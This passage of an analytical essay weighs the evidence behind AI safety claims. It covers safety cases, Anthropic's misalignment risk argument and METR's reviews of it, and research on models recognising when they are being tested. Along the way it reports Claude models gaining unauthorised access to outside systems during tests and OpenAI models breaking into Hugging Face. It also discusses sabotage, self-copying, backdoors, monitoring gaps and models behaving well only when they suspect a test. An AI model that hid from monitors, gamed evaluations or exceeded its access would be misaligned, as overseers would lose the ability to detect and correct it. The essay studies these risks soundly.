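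Navaie compares this with medicine, where drug companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how they make the drug. The comparison works well for a test of how a chatbot treats people in crisis, because researchers can describe the test and its results without revealing how the company trained the model. It works less well for METR's November assessment, because much of the evidence of danger was a trade secret.

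The strict view is hardest to apply to the worst dangers. Navaie thinks claims about these dangers need the strongest evidence, but researchers also have the most reason to withhold that evidence. If only vetted outsiders can examine it, everyone else has to rely on their testimony. A signed record names the people who decided what to withhold and gives their general reasons, which is more than the public usually gets now. Someone who insists on seeing the tests would still have to suspend belief in many of the claims that matter most.

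## The view that evidence needs a written argument

Even a complete set of test results has to be interpreted. Three thousand clean trials on a company's own server are evidence of how a system will behave for customers only if the trials resembled what customers do, and the results alone can't settle that. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power therefore expect the makers of a dangerous system to write a safety case, which is an argument from the evidence that the system is safe enough to use. On this view, a safety claim about AI deserves belief once somebody has written such an argument for it and the argument has withstood criticism.

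Safety cases became common largely because older methods had failed. Regulators used to give companies detailed rules, and companies could follow every rule without thinking hard about what might go wrong on their own sites. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended requiring the operator of each platform to identify the major dangers there and show that it had them under control.

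### Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction* breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. Evidence includes test results and records of use. An argument is the rule for inferring a claim from the evidence, or a larger claim from several smaller ones. People who publish test results often leave readers to supply the argument.

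Suppose a company wants to show that its coding assistant will hardly ever destroy a customer's work. A small safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the current version of the assistant permanently destroys a customer's file in fewer than one task in a million.
- Reasoning: a file is gone for good only if the assistant deletes it by mistake and the backup then fails. If these two failures are independent, the chance of both is one chance multiplied by the other.
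  - Sub-claim A: the assistant deletes a file by mistake in fewer than one task in 1,000. Evidence: 3,000 trials without a mistaken deletion.
  - Sub-claim B: the backup fails fewer than once in 1,000 times. Evidence: 3,000 test restorations, all successful.
  - Sub-claim C: whatever makes the assistant delete a file does not also damage the backup. Evidence: the assistant has no password for the backup server, and a security team could not reach the server through it.
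  - Sub-claim D: the trials used the current version and resembled customers' real tasks. Evidence: a log of versions, and a comparison with a random sample of real tasks.

By the 3/n rule, testing the main claim directly would take three million clean tasks. This argument needs only 6,000 tests, but it depends heavily on sub-claim C. If a confused assistant could also wipe the backups, the true rate of loss might be close to one in 1,000, and neither set of tests would have shown it. Someone who saw only the test results could easily miss this risk.

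### Knowledge that could be wrong

A safety case depends on premises about customers, attackers and equipment that may turn out false, so it cannot prove its conclusion mathematically. Philosophers who defend safety cases reply that most human knowledge cannot be proved that way either. They hold that someone knows a system is acceptably safe if the claim is true and a generally reliable process, such as reading and understanding the test results, has given them good reasons to believe it. They call this fallible knowledge because the reasons, though good, do not rule out a mistake.

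One of their examples is an AI system that predicts when a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early or too late can harm the patient. If the system is acceptably safe, a hospital that has studied a sound safety case can know that it is. If the system later proves unsafe, the hospital never knew it was safe, although it may have been justified in believing so. These philosophers regard "acceptably safe" as a factual claim because somebody has already made the value judgement about how many wrong predictions to accept.

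Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who work on safety-critical systems, set a higher standard in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want the sub-claims, if true, to guarantee the claim above them. Any doubt must then be about the evidence or a stated assumption, where readers can find it, and not about the reasoning. Sub-claims A and B would fail this standard without C and D. Bloomfield and Rushby also judge evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its opposite, much as Mayo does with severe tests. They say the argument's writers should search until they can think of no credible new information that would change the decision.

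That is hard for AI developers, who find out what a model can do only after training it. *A Structured Approach* (January 2026) offers reusable patterns for four problems that this creates or worsens: capabilities discovered during testing, tasks with no agreed right answer, models that change after release, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders. Tenders have no answer key, and in such cases developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. A reader can check this comparison, but it is only as good as the old system, which may never have had its own safety assessment. The paper also proposes that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each safety case, and that a shared registry keep the approved versions so that anyone overseeing a system could trace what changed after an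 update.

### How confidence shrinks and recovers

Every sub-claim is open to some doubt, and the doubts accumulate. If an argument needs eight sub-claims, each has a 95 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all eight are true is:

0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

A reader could find every step convincing and still have only 66 per cent confidence in the argument. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, the reader would need about 99.4 per cent confidence in each step.

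If the sub-claims are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent. It is 60 per cent if no two of them can be false together, because their eight 5 per cent chances of being false then add up to 40 per cent. It is 95 per cent if they are either all true or all false. These figures are not quite the probability that the system is safe, since it may be safe for a reason the argument left out.

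Separate lines of argument can raise confidence again. Suppose two arguments for the same conclusion each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so the chance that at least one is sound is 96 per cent. Britain's nuclear regulator applies this idea to safety-critical software by asking for evidence that the makers worked to a high standard and, separately, for independent checks of the finished product.

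The gain is smaller if the arguments share an assumption. If the second argument is unsound in 70 per cent of the cases where the first is unsound, the chance that at least one is sound is only 86 per cent.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains one of the most detailed arguments of this kind that any AI developer has made public. Its 186 pages cover Anthropic's models as of July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, which staff used heavily. The part on misalignment most resembles a safety case.

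It considers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might deliberately tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later disaster more likely. This excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic lists eight ways such tampering could happen. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding back doors in code or by corrupting their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

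Anthropic divides misalignment into a known kind and two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment would affect behaviour across a wide range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

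Eight claims then support the conclusion that the total is small:

| Claim | Anthropic's main reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose | In tests, they are poor at reasoning and acting without leaving visible traces |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The faults seen so far look like attempts to finish a task, with no sign of hidden aims |
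| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Four lines of evidence, from earlier models, deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and alignment tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar but weaker evidence, and the many steps a model would have to get right |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need many attempts, and monitoring would probably catch one |
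| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Models' limited ability to evade oversight, though Anthropic relies more on such misalignment being unlikely |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Staff looked for other routes to catastrophe and found none that would change the result |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Planting it without detection would be hard, and few people have a motive |

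Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the rating was "very low" in February and that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The argument alone would have put the risk from the eight listed routes at "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

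The 66 per cent calculation doesn't carry over directly, because these claims are not independent and the conclusion does not need all of them. Claims 3 and 6, for example, back each other up. If pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, it matters less whether safeguards would contain it. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic must have failed to detect it, and so would probably not have contained it either. He is right that Claim 6 is weakest if pervasive misalignment exists, which is when the argument needs it.

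Claim 3 combines several moderate judgements into a strong one. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make pervasive misalignment "unlikely", while its experiments with harmful training and its review of the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely". Suppose each of these four lines of evidence would wrongly clear a misaligned model 30 per cent of the time and would always clear a safe one. If they are independent, all four would wrongly clear only 0.8 per cent of misaligned models, and the likelihood ratio in favour of safety would be over 120. But if one misaligned model in ten hides well enough to pass all four, the share wrongly cleared rises to about 11 per cent and the ratio falls to about 9.

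Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1, that models cannot hide well, were false. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also concedes that models may know more than researchers believe about how people monitor them. The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to conceal them in those tests.

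Claim 5 relies partly on harmful attempts being repeated. If monitoring had an independent one-in-ten chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of 30 about 96 per cent of the time. An irreversible act, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, may give the monitors only one chance, so Anthropic makes a separate argument for those cases. Attempts are also not always independent, because a monitor that does not cover some part of the company's systems will miss every attempt there.

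Anthropic has had a gap like this in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and staff came across the fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

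The models' instructions had wrongly described the tests as simulations without internet access, so the incidents are weak evidence of hidden aims. They are better evidence about monitoring, because the fourth incident took place in January and Anthropic did not know about it when it rated the risk "very low" the following month. A company's statement that it has not seen a behaviour supports a claim only to the extent that the company would have noticed the behaviour.

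Claim 7 is hard to support with any evidence, because nobody can test a list for dangers that its writers did not imagine. Mowshowitz accepts that the eight routes are plausible, but argues that dealing with them shows little about dangers outside the list, since Anthropic prepared its defences with those eight in mind. He points to the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, where much of the damage was a side effect of models pursuing a task. Anthropic's focus on deliberate harm would largely leave out such side effects.

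### METR's October review

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Although Anthropic had a veto, METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in these ways. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also included examples missing from the public one, which made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

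In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished three arguments a developer can make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from doing so, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. Anthropic uses all three. Claim 1 is mostly about inability, Claims 5 and 6 are about control, and Claims 3 and 4 are about trustworthiness. In effect, METR accepted the conclusion based on the inability argument and found the other two much weaker.

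An argument from inability may not last long. Each new model can do more, so someone has to make the argument again each time, and at some point it will stop being true. Developers would then have to rely on control and trustworthiness, where METR thought Anthropic's evidence fell short. A reader who saw only the shared verdict of "low" would not know that METR had found this weakness.

### A true conclusion with inadequate support

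METR had reached a similar verdict in May about a different danger. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate to establish this. If it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

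Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 15 randomly chosen people had all said no, as many as 18 per cent of the staff might still have said yes. METR also found that the argument covered full automation but not the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job. A better survey would not have fixed this gap. Anthropic planned some changes after seeing the criticism, and METR updated its review to take account of them. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concludes that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

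METR had other reasons to think the risk was very low. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the necessary research in key fields, and since the model's release nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of those fields. METR had this second reason in May only because the model was already out, so it could not have justified the release.

If the conclusion was true, as METR believed, then someone who accepted it because of the survey had a true belief without adequate grounds, like Clifford's shipowner in the version where the ship arrives safely. METR had better grounds for the same belief, but at the time both would have made the same predictions about Opus 4.6.

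Good grounds for a belief help people notice when it has stopped being true. If the next model were able to do the research, METR's evaluations could reveal this, whereas a small and badly framed survey might produce much the same answers as before. According to METR's November review, Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, although the risk of catastrophe was still low.

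METR's own grounds were also imperfect. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It relied partly on the model having been in use for some weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then that an early version of the model had been responsible for the January break-in. The break-in happened in a test and not in public use, so it does not refute METR's conclusion, but it shows that a record without incidents may be incomplete.

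### Premises that seem reasonable

A safety case can look scientific while resting on what Peirce called the a priori method, which means accepting whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Its writers may divide a claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until they reach statements that everyone in the room finds plausible. If they stop there, the argument is tidy, but they haven't tested it against anything outside their own minds.

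Parts of Anthropic's argument come close to this. Claim 7 depends largely on experienced people having thought hard and found nothing important missing. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 4 is probably true, but complains that Anthropic supports it with little more than its own experience. Experience is better than inclination, but the people making these judgements work for the same company and have studied the same family of models. Another company's experts might find a different list of dangers reasonable, just as Plato and Kepler found different arrangements of the planets reasonable.

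Anthropic's argument as a whole still differs from Peirce's a priori method, because the company raised its rating in response to the cybersecurity incidents. Writing the argument down also lets outsiders look for observations that its authors did not make. Anyone with access to a model can test a specific claim about whether it can hide its reasoning much more easily than a general feeling that it is safe. Words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely" make claims harder to test, because two people can agree on the word while having very different probabilities in mind.

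### Arguing for what one already believes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, made a more basic objection in 2011. If a company asks its engineers to show that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is safe and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Clifford had much the same worry about a shipowner inspecting a ship he already believed was seaworthy. The usual example is the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft, whose writers largely assumed that a plane with a long record must be safe.

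Leveson's remedy is to have engineers try to show how the system could be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the safety case but require its writers to search for defeaters, reasons a claim might be false or a step of the argument might fail. In the coding assistant's case, one defeater would be that the assistant could persuade an employee to delete a backup it could not reach itself. The writers would have to record this beside sub-claim C and then find evidence against it, change the system, or openly accept the remaining doubt and explain why it was small enough.

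Recording a doubt achieves little if it never affects the conclusion. Anthropic's report lists its limitations, including the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger than the company believes and that dangerous abilities will appear suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections in several places and then reaches the same conclusions anyway. This is a little harsh, since Anthropic gave uncertainty as its reason for rating the risk "low" rather than "very low". But readers cannot tell how much each doubt affected the rating, or what further findings would have changed it. Anthropic could fix this by writing down in advance which findings would raise the rating.

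Another remedy is to have someone else look for faults. Anthropic included a review by Claude in the report, and METR's reviews came from outside the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can also request an external review, but had not done so for the August report.

A good critic can make a written argument much more informative. Suppose a developer's staff can write a convincing safety case for 95 per cent of safe systems and 60 per cent of unsafe ones, because they are skilled and believe in their product. A convincing case then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. If a separate team discredits half of the convincing cases for unsafe systems but only 5 per cent of those for safe ones, a case that survives has a ratio of about 3. The second team must find faults that the first missed, which is unlikely if both teams rely on the same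 evidence and assumptions.

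## The view that belief should be withheld

A safety case that has survived a good critic may only triple a reader's odds that the safety claim is true, so someone who began with serious doubts will still have them. Sceptics think the evidence is then too weak to settle the matter, and that people in this position should not believe the claim. Sceptics can hold this view without believing that the system is dangerous, just as Clifford did not want the shipowner to assume that his ship would sink. They have several quite different reasons for thinking the evidence is too weak.

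### Reliable but fragile

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that chatbots and similar systems usually give accurate answers, but argues that people should still not trust them as sources of information. The argument runs as follows:

1. Trusting a source means, at the least, relying on it.
2. It is appropriate to rely on something only if it could not easily fail.
3. Something can succeed nearly every time and still be able to fail easily. Pritchard calls such a success fragile.
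4. The accuracy of generative AI is fragile.
5. People should therefore not trust generative AI, however often it is right.
6. Knowledge also requires a belief that could not easily have been false, so nobody can come to know something just by taking an AI system's word for it.

Pritchard illustrates fragility with a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw. The point about knowledge comes from lotteries, where someone who believes a ticket has lost because the odds are long is almost certainly right but doesn't know that it has lost. They would know if they read the result in a respected newspaper, because newspapers take care to print the right numbers.

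Hallucinations, in which a system presents invented information as fact and may even cite sources that do not exist, are evidence that AI's accuracy is fragile. When a user objects, the system usually withdraws the claim at once. Pritchard takes this as a sign that the system's answers do not depend on a concern for truth, and that it was neither confused nor lying. Systems that describe images can also be right about one picture and badly wrong about another that looks identical to a person.

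The parachute example is less clear than it seems, because a 1 per cent chance of death would put most people off even without the design flaw. Suppose instead that two parachutes each fail once in a million jumps. One nearly fails on every jump, while the other opens perfectly unless it has a rare manufacturing defect. If those rates were certain never to change, a jumper would have no reason to prefer either. Fragility matters largely because the rates might change, and a parachute that always nearly fails is less likely to keep its good record in damp weather or after careless packing.

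AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that hallucinations have become less common. Pritchard could reply that the problem is how easily they happen rather than how often.

Much of the argument doesn't carry over to safety claims, because it is about believing an AI system's statements. Someone can believe that a chatbot rarely gives dangerous medical advice without trusting its statements. The evidence might be that doctors checked a sample of its answers and counted the dangerous ones, and the chatbot's hallucinations would not make that count less accurate. The lottery example doesn't apply to most safety claims either, because they are claims about odds, such as the claim that a system causes harm less than once in a million uses. People can know that a ticket is very unlikely to win, even though they can't know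 from the odds alone that it has lost.

The worry about fragility does apply to AI models. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a test but comply when someone changes a few words, and the count of refusals would not reveal this. Testers can check for this fragility by varying their requests slightly and reporting how small a change makes the model comply. A model that passes the test may still fail sometimes, but Pritchard's standard allows for that as long as the belief could not easily have been false. The standard is therefore compatible with the fallible knowledge that defenders of safety cases claim.

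### Trust and responsibility

Some philosophers think it makes no sense to trust a machine. They start from Baier's distinction between relying on a rope and trusting a person who can answer for their actions. Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that nobody can hold an AI system responsible for what it does, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it. Calling it trustworthy would then be a category mistake, like calling a thermometer honest. Ryan also worried that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

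Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a trustworthy informant has to believe what they say. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a creationist schoolteacher gives excellent lessons on evolution because her job requires it, though she believes none of what she teaches. Her pupils can rely on the lessons, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out. In Pritchard's view, generative AI doesn't understand its own output and so cannot believe it. Researchers disagree about whether language models understand anything. Ryan's argument is safer because it doesn't depend on that question, since even a system that understood its output could not compensate a patient it had harmed.

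Neither argument shows that belief in a safety claim is unjustified, because such a belief requires only reliance. Pritchard gives the example of a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly checks his work. A client who knows about the checks can reasonably rely on the adviser without trusting him. A hospital can rely on a diagnostic system in the same way if competent people check its results and somebody has accepted responsibility for its mistakes. The category mistake is dangerous mainly when it keeps people from noticing that nobody has accepted that responsibility.

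### A model with no fixed use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that people usually cannot tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone, because the harm depends on how someone uses its output. A phishing email tricks its recipient into opening a malicious web page or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the page. A developer could guarantee that the model never writes a phishing email only by making it refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are ordinary questions about biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later.

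The same model can also behave differently in different products. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two products that use the same model to advise doctors. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medication and allergies. A test of the model alone would give both products the same score. They also gave three leading models the same instructions to help users check the models' answers. One model's score for this rose to the maximum, while another's did not change, so a safeguard that works with one model may not work with another.

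Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk unless somebody defines its operating conditions. Khlaaf also points out that software fails because of design faults, not at random like a worn mechanical part.

No finite set of tests covers every input, as Navaie points out, but evidence may still limit the risk when future inputs resemble those tested. Driverless cars, for example, meet an unlimited variety of street scenes, yet tomorrow's streets will be much like today's. The uses of a general-purpose model are less stable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise warns that patterns of use are hard to predict and that test conditions always differ somewhat from real ones.

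Suppose a model handles a million representative requests without causing harm. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on requests like these is probably below three in a million. If one request in 1,000 is later of a new kind, and the model fails on a tenth of those, the overall rate becomes:

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is 100 failures per million requests, more than 30 times the earlier limit. Another million tests of the old kind would not have revealed the problem.

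Khlaaf's remedy is to borrow the operational design domain from automated driving. A system's makers specify the conditions in which it should work properly, and assessors look for hazards within those conditions and ways the system might leave them. One of Khlaaf's examples is a rule that a driverless car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another vehicle travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. People can test a claim this specific. The makers then have to keep the system within its conditions, which is harder for a chatbot that anyone can use than for a taxi that operates in one city.

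Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument mainly to misuse, and think it holds less strongly for accidents and bias. They also exempt output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The phishing example is weaker when an AI agent both writes the email and builds the malicious page, because the agent then has access to the evidence of harm. The argument gives good reason to withhold belief from the bare claim that a general-purpose model is safe, but much less reason to doubt a well-tested claim about one product under stated conditions.

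### Acting without belief

People who withhold belief still have to decide whether to use a system. William James made this point in his reply to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He pointed out that gaining truths and avoiding errors are different aims, since someone who believes nothing avoids every error but misses every truth. He compared Clifford's advice to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a wound.

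James allowed people to believe without sufficient evidence only when they had to choose between live possibilities, the choice was momentous and evidence could not settle it. He thought that leaving such a question open was itself a decision that risked losing the truth. Whether to use an AI system in an understaffed hospital can be such a choice, because patients will be treated without it if the managers do not decide.

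The managers must choose what to do, but they can do that without believing that the system is safe. Clifford thought people often had a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justified belief, partly because acting can produce better evidence. James's most convincing examples are of little use here because they involve beliefs that help to make themselves true. For example, train passengers can overpower a few robbers if each believes that the others will join in. Believing that a model is safe does not help to make it safe, and may make people less careful.

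Peirce separated belief from science more sharply in his 1898 lectures in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He said that belief, by which he meant a willingness to act on a proposition in a crisis, "has no place in science at all". He thought scientists only accept propositions for the time being and should be glad to discover that one is false. In matters of vital importance, he advised people to rely on instinct and sentiment.

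Peirce's advice on vital matters seems to contradict his 1877 argument that science is the best way to settle beliefs. In *Peirce on vital matters and the scientific method*, Gava suggests that the conflict is smaller than it looks, because science produces stable beliefs in the long run, whereas a crisis requires a decision soon. On Gava's reading, Peirce advises against starting a scientific inquiry when the stakes are high, the answer is uncertain and time is short, but people may still use what science has already established.

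Peirce's case for instinct doesn't work well for AI. He thought instincts were reliable because experience had corrected them over many generations, and nobody has that much experience of learned systems. His distinction between accepting and believing is more useful. Hookway (2000), in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, explains that an applied scientist has to ask separately whether a hypothesis has survived enough tests to use in further research and whether it has survived enough to use in surgery or engineering. A developer's researchers could reasonably assume that a model is honest when planning their next experiment, without having nearly enough evidence to let it run a power station.

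### The decision threshold

A simple calculation shows how to act on a probability without first turning it into a belief. Let B be the benefit if a system works, L the loss if it causes a disaster, and p the chance of disaster, with both outcomes measured against not using it. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if:

(1 − p) × B − p × L > 0

which means that:

p < B / (B + L)

If B is 1 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 0.5 per cent thinks everything will very probably be fine, but should still not go ahead, because the average result is a loss of about 4.

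When little is at stake, a system that will probably fail can still be worth using. Suppose a program suggests possible faults in computer code, and a false lead wastes half as much time as a correct one saves. The program is then worth using as long as fewer than two-thirds of its suggestions are wrong, so an error rate of 60 per cent would be acceptable.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a company gets the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the loss, its threshold is about 1 per cent, ten times society's. A company could therefore judge the evidence correctly and still release a system that is too risky for everyone else.

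The hardest part is estimating p, the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound way of doing this. There are no similar past events from which to calculate a rate, and no theory that predicts one, whereas physics helps to predict the rate of asteroid impacts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among experienced forecasters. If the threshold for acting were 1 per cent, the two groups would make opposite decisions.

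A forecaster's record is little help in judging forecasts of such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better. They also warn that when the possible loss is enormous, the calculation becomes Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. As L grows, the threshold approaches zero, so almost nothing would be allowed.

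Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible, but such policies may be too weak if the risk is high. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about the probability of something unprecedented. The threshold is much more useful for harms that people can count, such as car crashes or deleted files.

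### The cost of waiting

The calculation so far assumes that nothing gets worse while people wait. If waiting costs C, the threshold rises to:

(B + C) / (B + L)

With B at 1 and L at 1,000, a loss of 1 from waiting doubles the threshold to about 0.2 per cent. Raising it to 1 per cent would require a loss from waiting about nine times the value of success. James is therefore right that withholding belief involves a loss, but when L is very large, the loss from waiting must also be large to change the decision.

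People can also begin with a small trial. This is useful if it provides evidence or cuts the possible loss by a larger factor than the benefit. If a trial has a hundredth of the benefit but a thousandth of the possible loss, the highest acceptable probability of that loss is about 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Medicine is the usual example of acting on incomplete evidence. If 3,000 patients take a new drug without a serious reaction, the 3/n rule excludes only reactions more common than about one in 1,000. Regulators may license the drug anyway, because patients also suffer without treatment, and then collect reports of rarer side effects. But they sometimes refuse. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration, would not approve thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. She made the right decision without yet knowing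 that the drug caused severe birth defects.

A drug licence is more limited than permission to release a general-purpose model. It covers a particular substance for stated conditions and doses, and an independent regulator has to approve it. Doctors can prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the trials may provide little evidence about the risks of those uses. Regulators can withdraw a drug after the first injuries and prevent most of the harm it would have caused. A company can do the same with a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, and withdrawal comes too late if a single failure has already done most of the damage.

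## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Developers try to find a model's faults before release, mostly by testing it, because withdrawing the model later does not undo the harm it has already caused. The tests help only if the model behaves in them much as it will with customers. People who accept only open tests that could have failed depend on this most directly. Safety cases depend on it too. The coding assistant's safety case, for example, included the claim that the trials resembled customers' real tasks. Most testimony also depends on it, because outside evaluators largely report what they saw in tests. People who rely on a record of use depend on it least, but a new version has no such record, so much of their confidence in that version has to come from testing.

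A language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, because it responds to text and the text of a test often differs from the text of ordinary use. Models also learn a good deal from their training data about how people test AI, so a model may detect differences that its testers didn't intend and behave differently because of them. Peirce's copper disc, by contrast, behaves the same whether or not anyone is experimenting on it, because copper doesn't respond to the experimenter's purpose.

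### Recognising a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking which of the two it came from. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output would go to a user or to someone scoring it. They used the answers to calculate how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models ranged from 76 per cent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 89 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

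These scores are too rough to rank models that are close together. The choice of questions changed a model's score by up to eight points, and all six models in a side comparison rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The general result matches the first systematic measurement, which Needham and colleagues ran in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts. The top scores in that study were 83 per cent overall and 95 per cent on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

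Larger models seem better at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined the internals of models whose weights anyone can download, and found that larger models separate the two more clearly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could use the internal activity of all six models they examined to distinguish test prompts from real ones.

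*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, found a much larger difference using the company's own data. When asked to classify transcripts of its own work, GPT-5.2 classed between 98.9 and 100 per cent of those from each of six groups of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of about 300,000 real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

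An unsafe model with this ability could behave well whenever it suspected a test. It would pass nearly every standard test, but it would mistake only about one in 20 real conversations for a test and behave well in those. Nothing in the study indicates that GPT-5.2 did this.

All these experiments measure what a model can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what it would notice unasked, which relies on the untested assumption that models answer honestly. Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked. In tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims), the model wrote in 27 per cent of runs that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. In tests for cheating on coding and similar tasks, it did so in only 1.2 per cent of runs, although it had identified every one of those tests when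 asked. It may have noticed more often than it wrote, or it may not have been thinking about whether it was being tested.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

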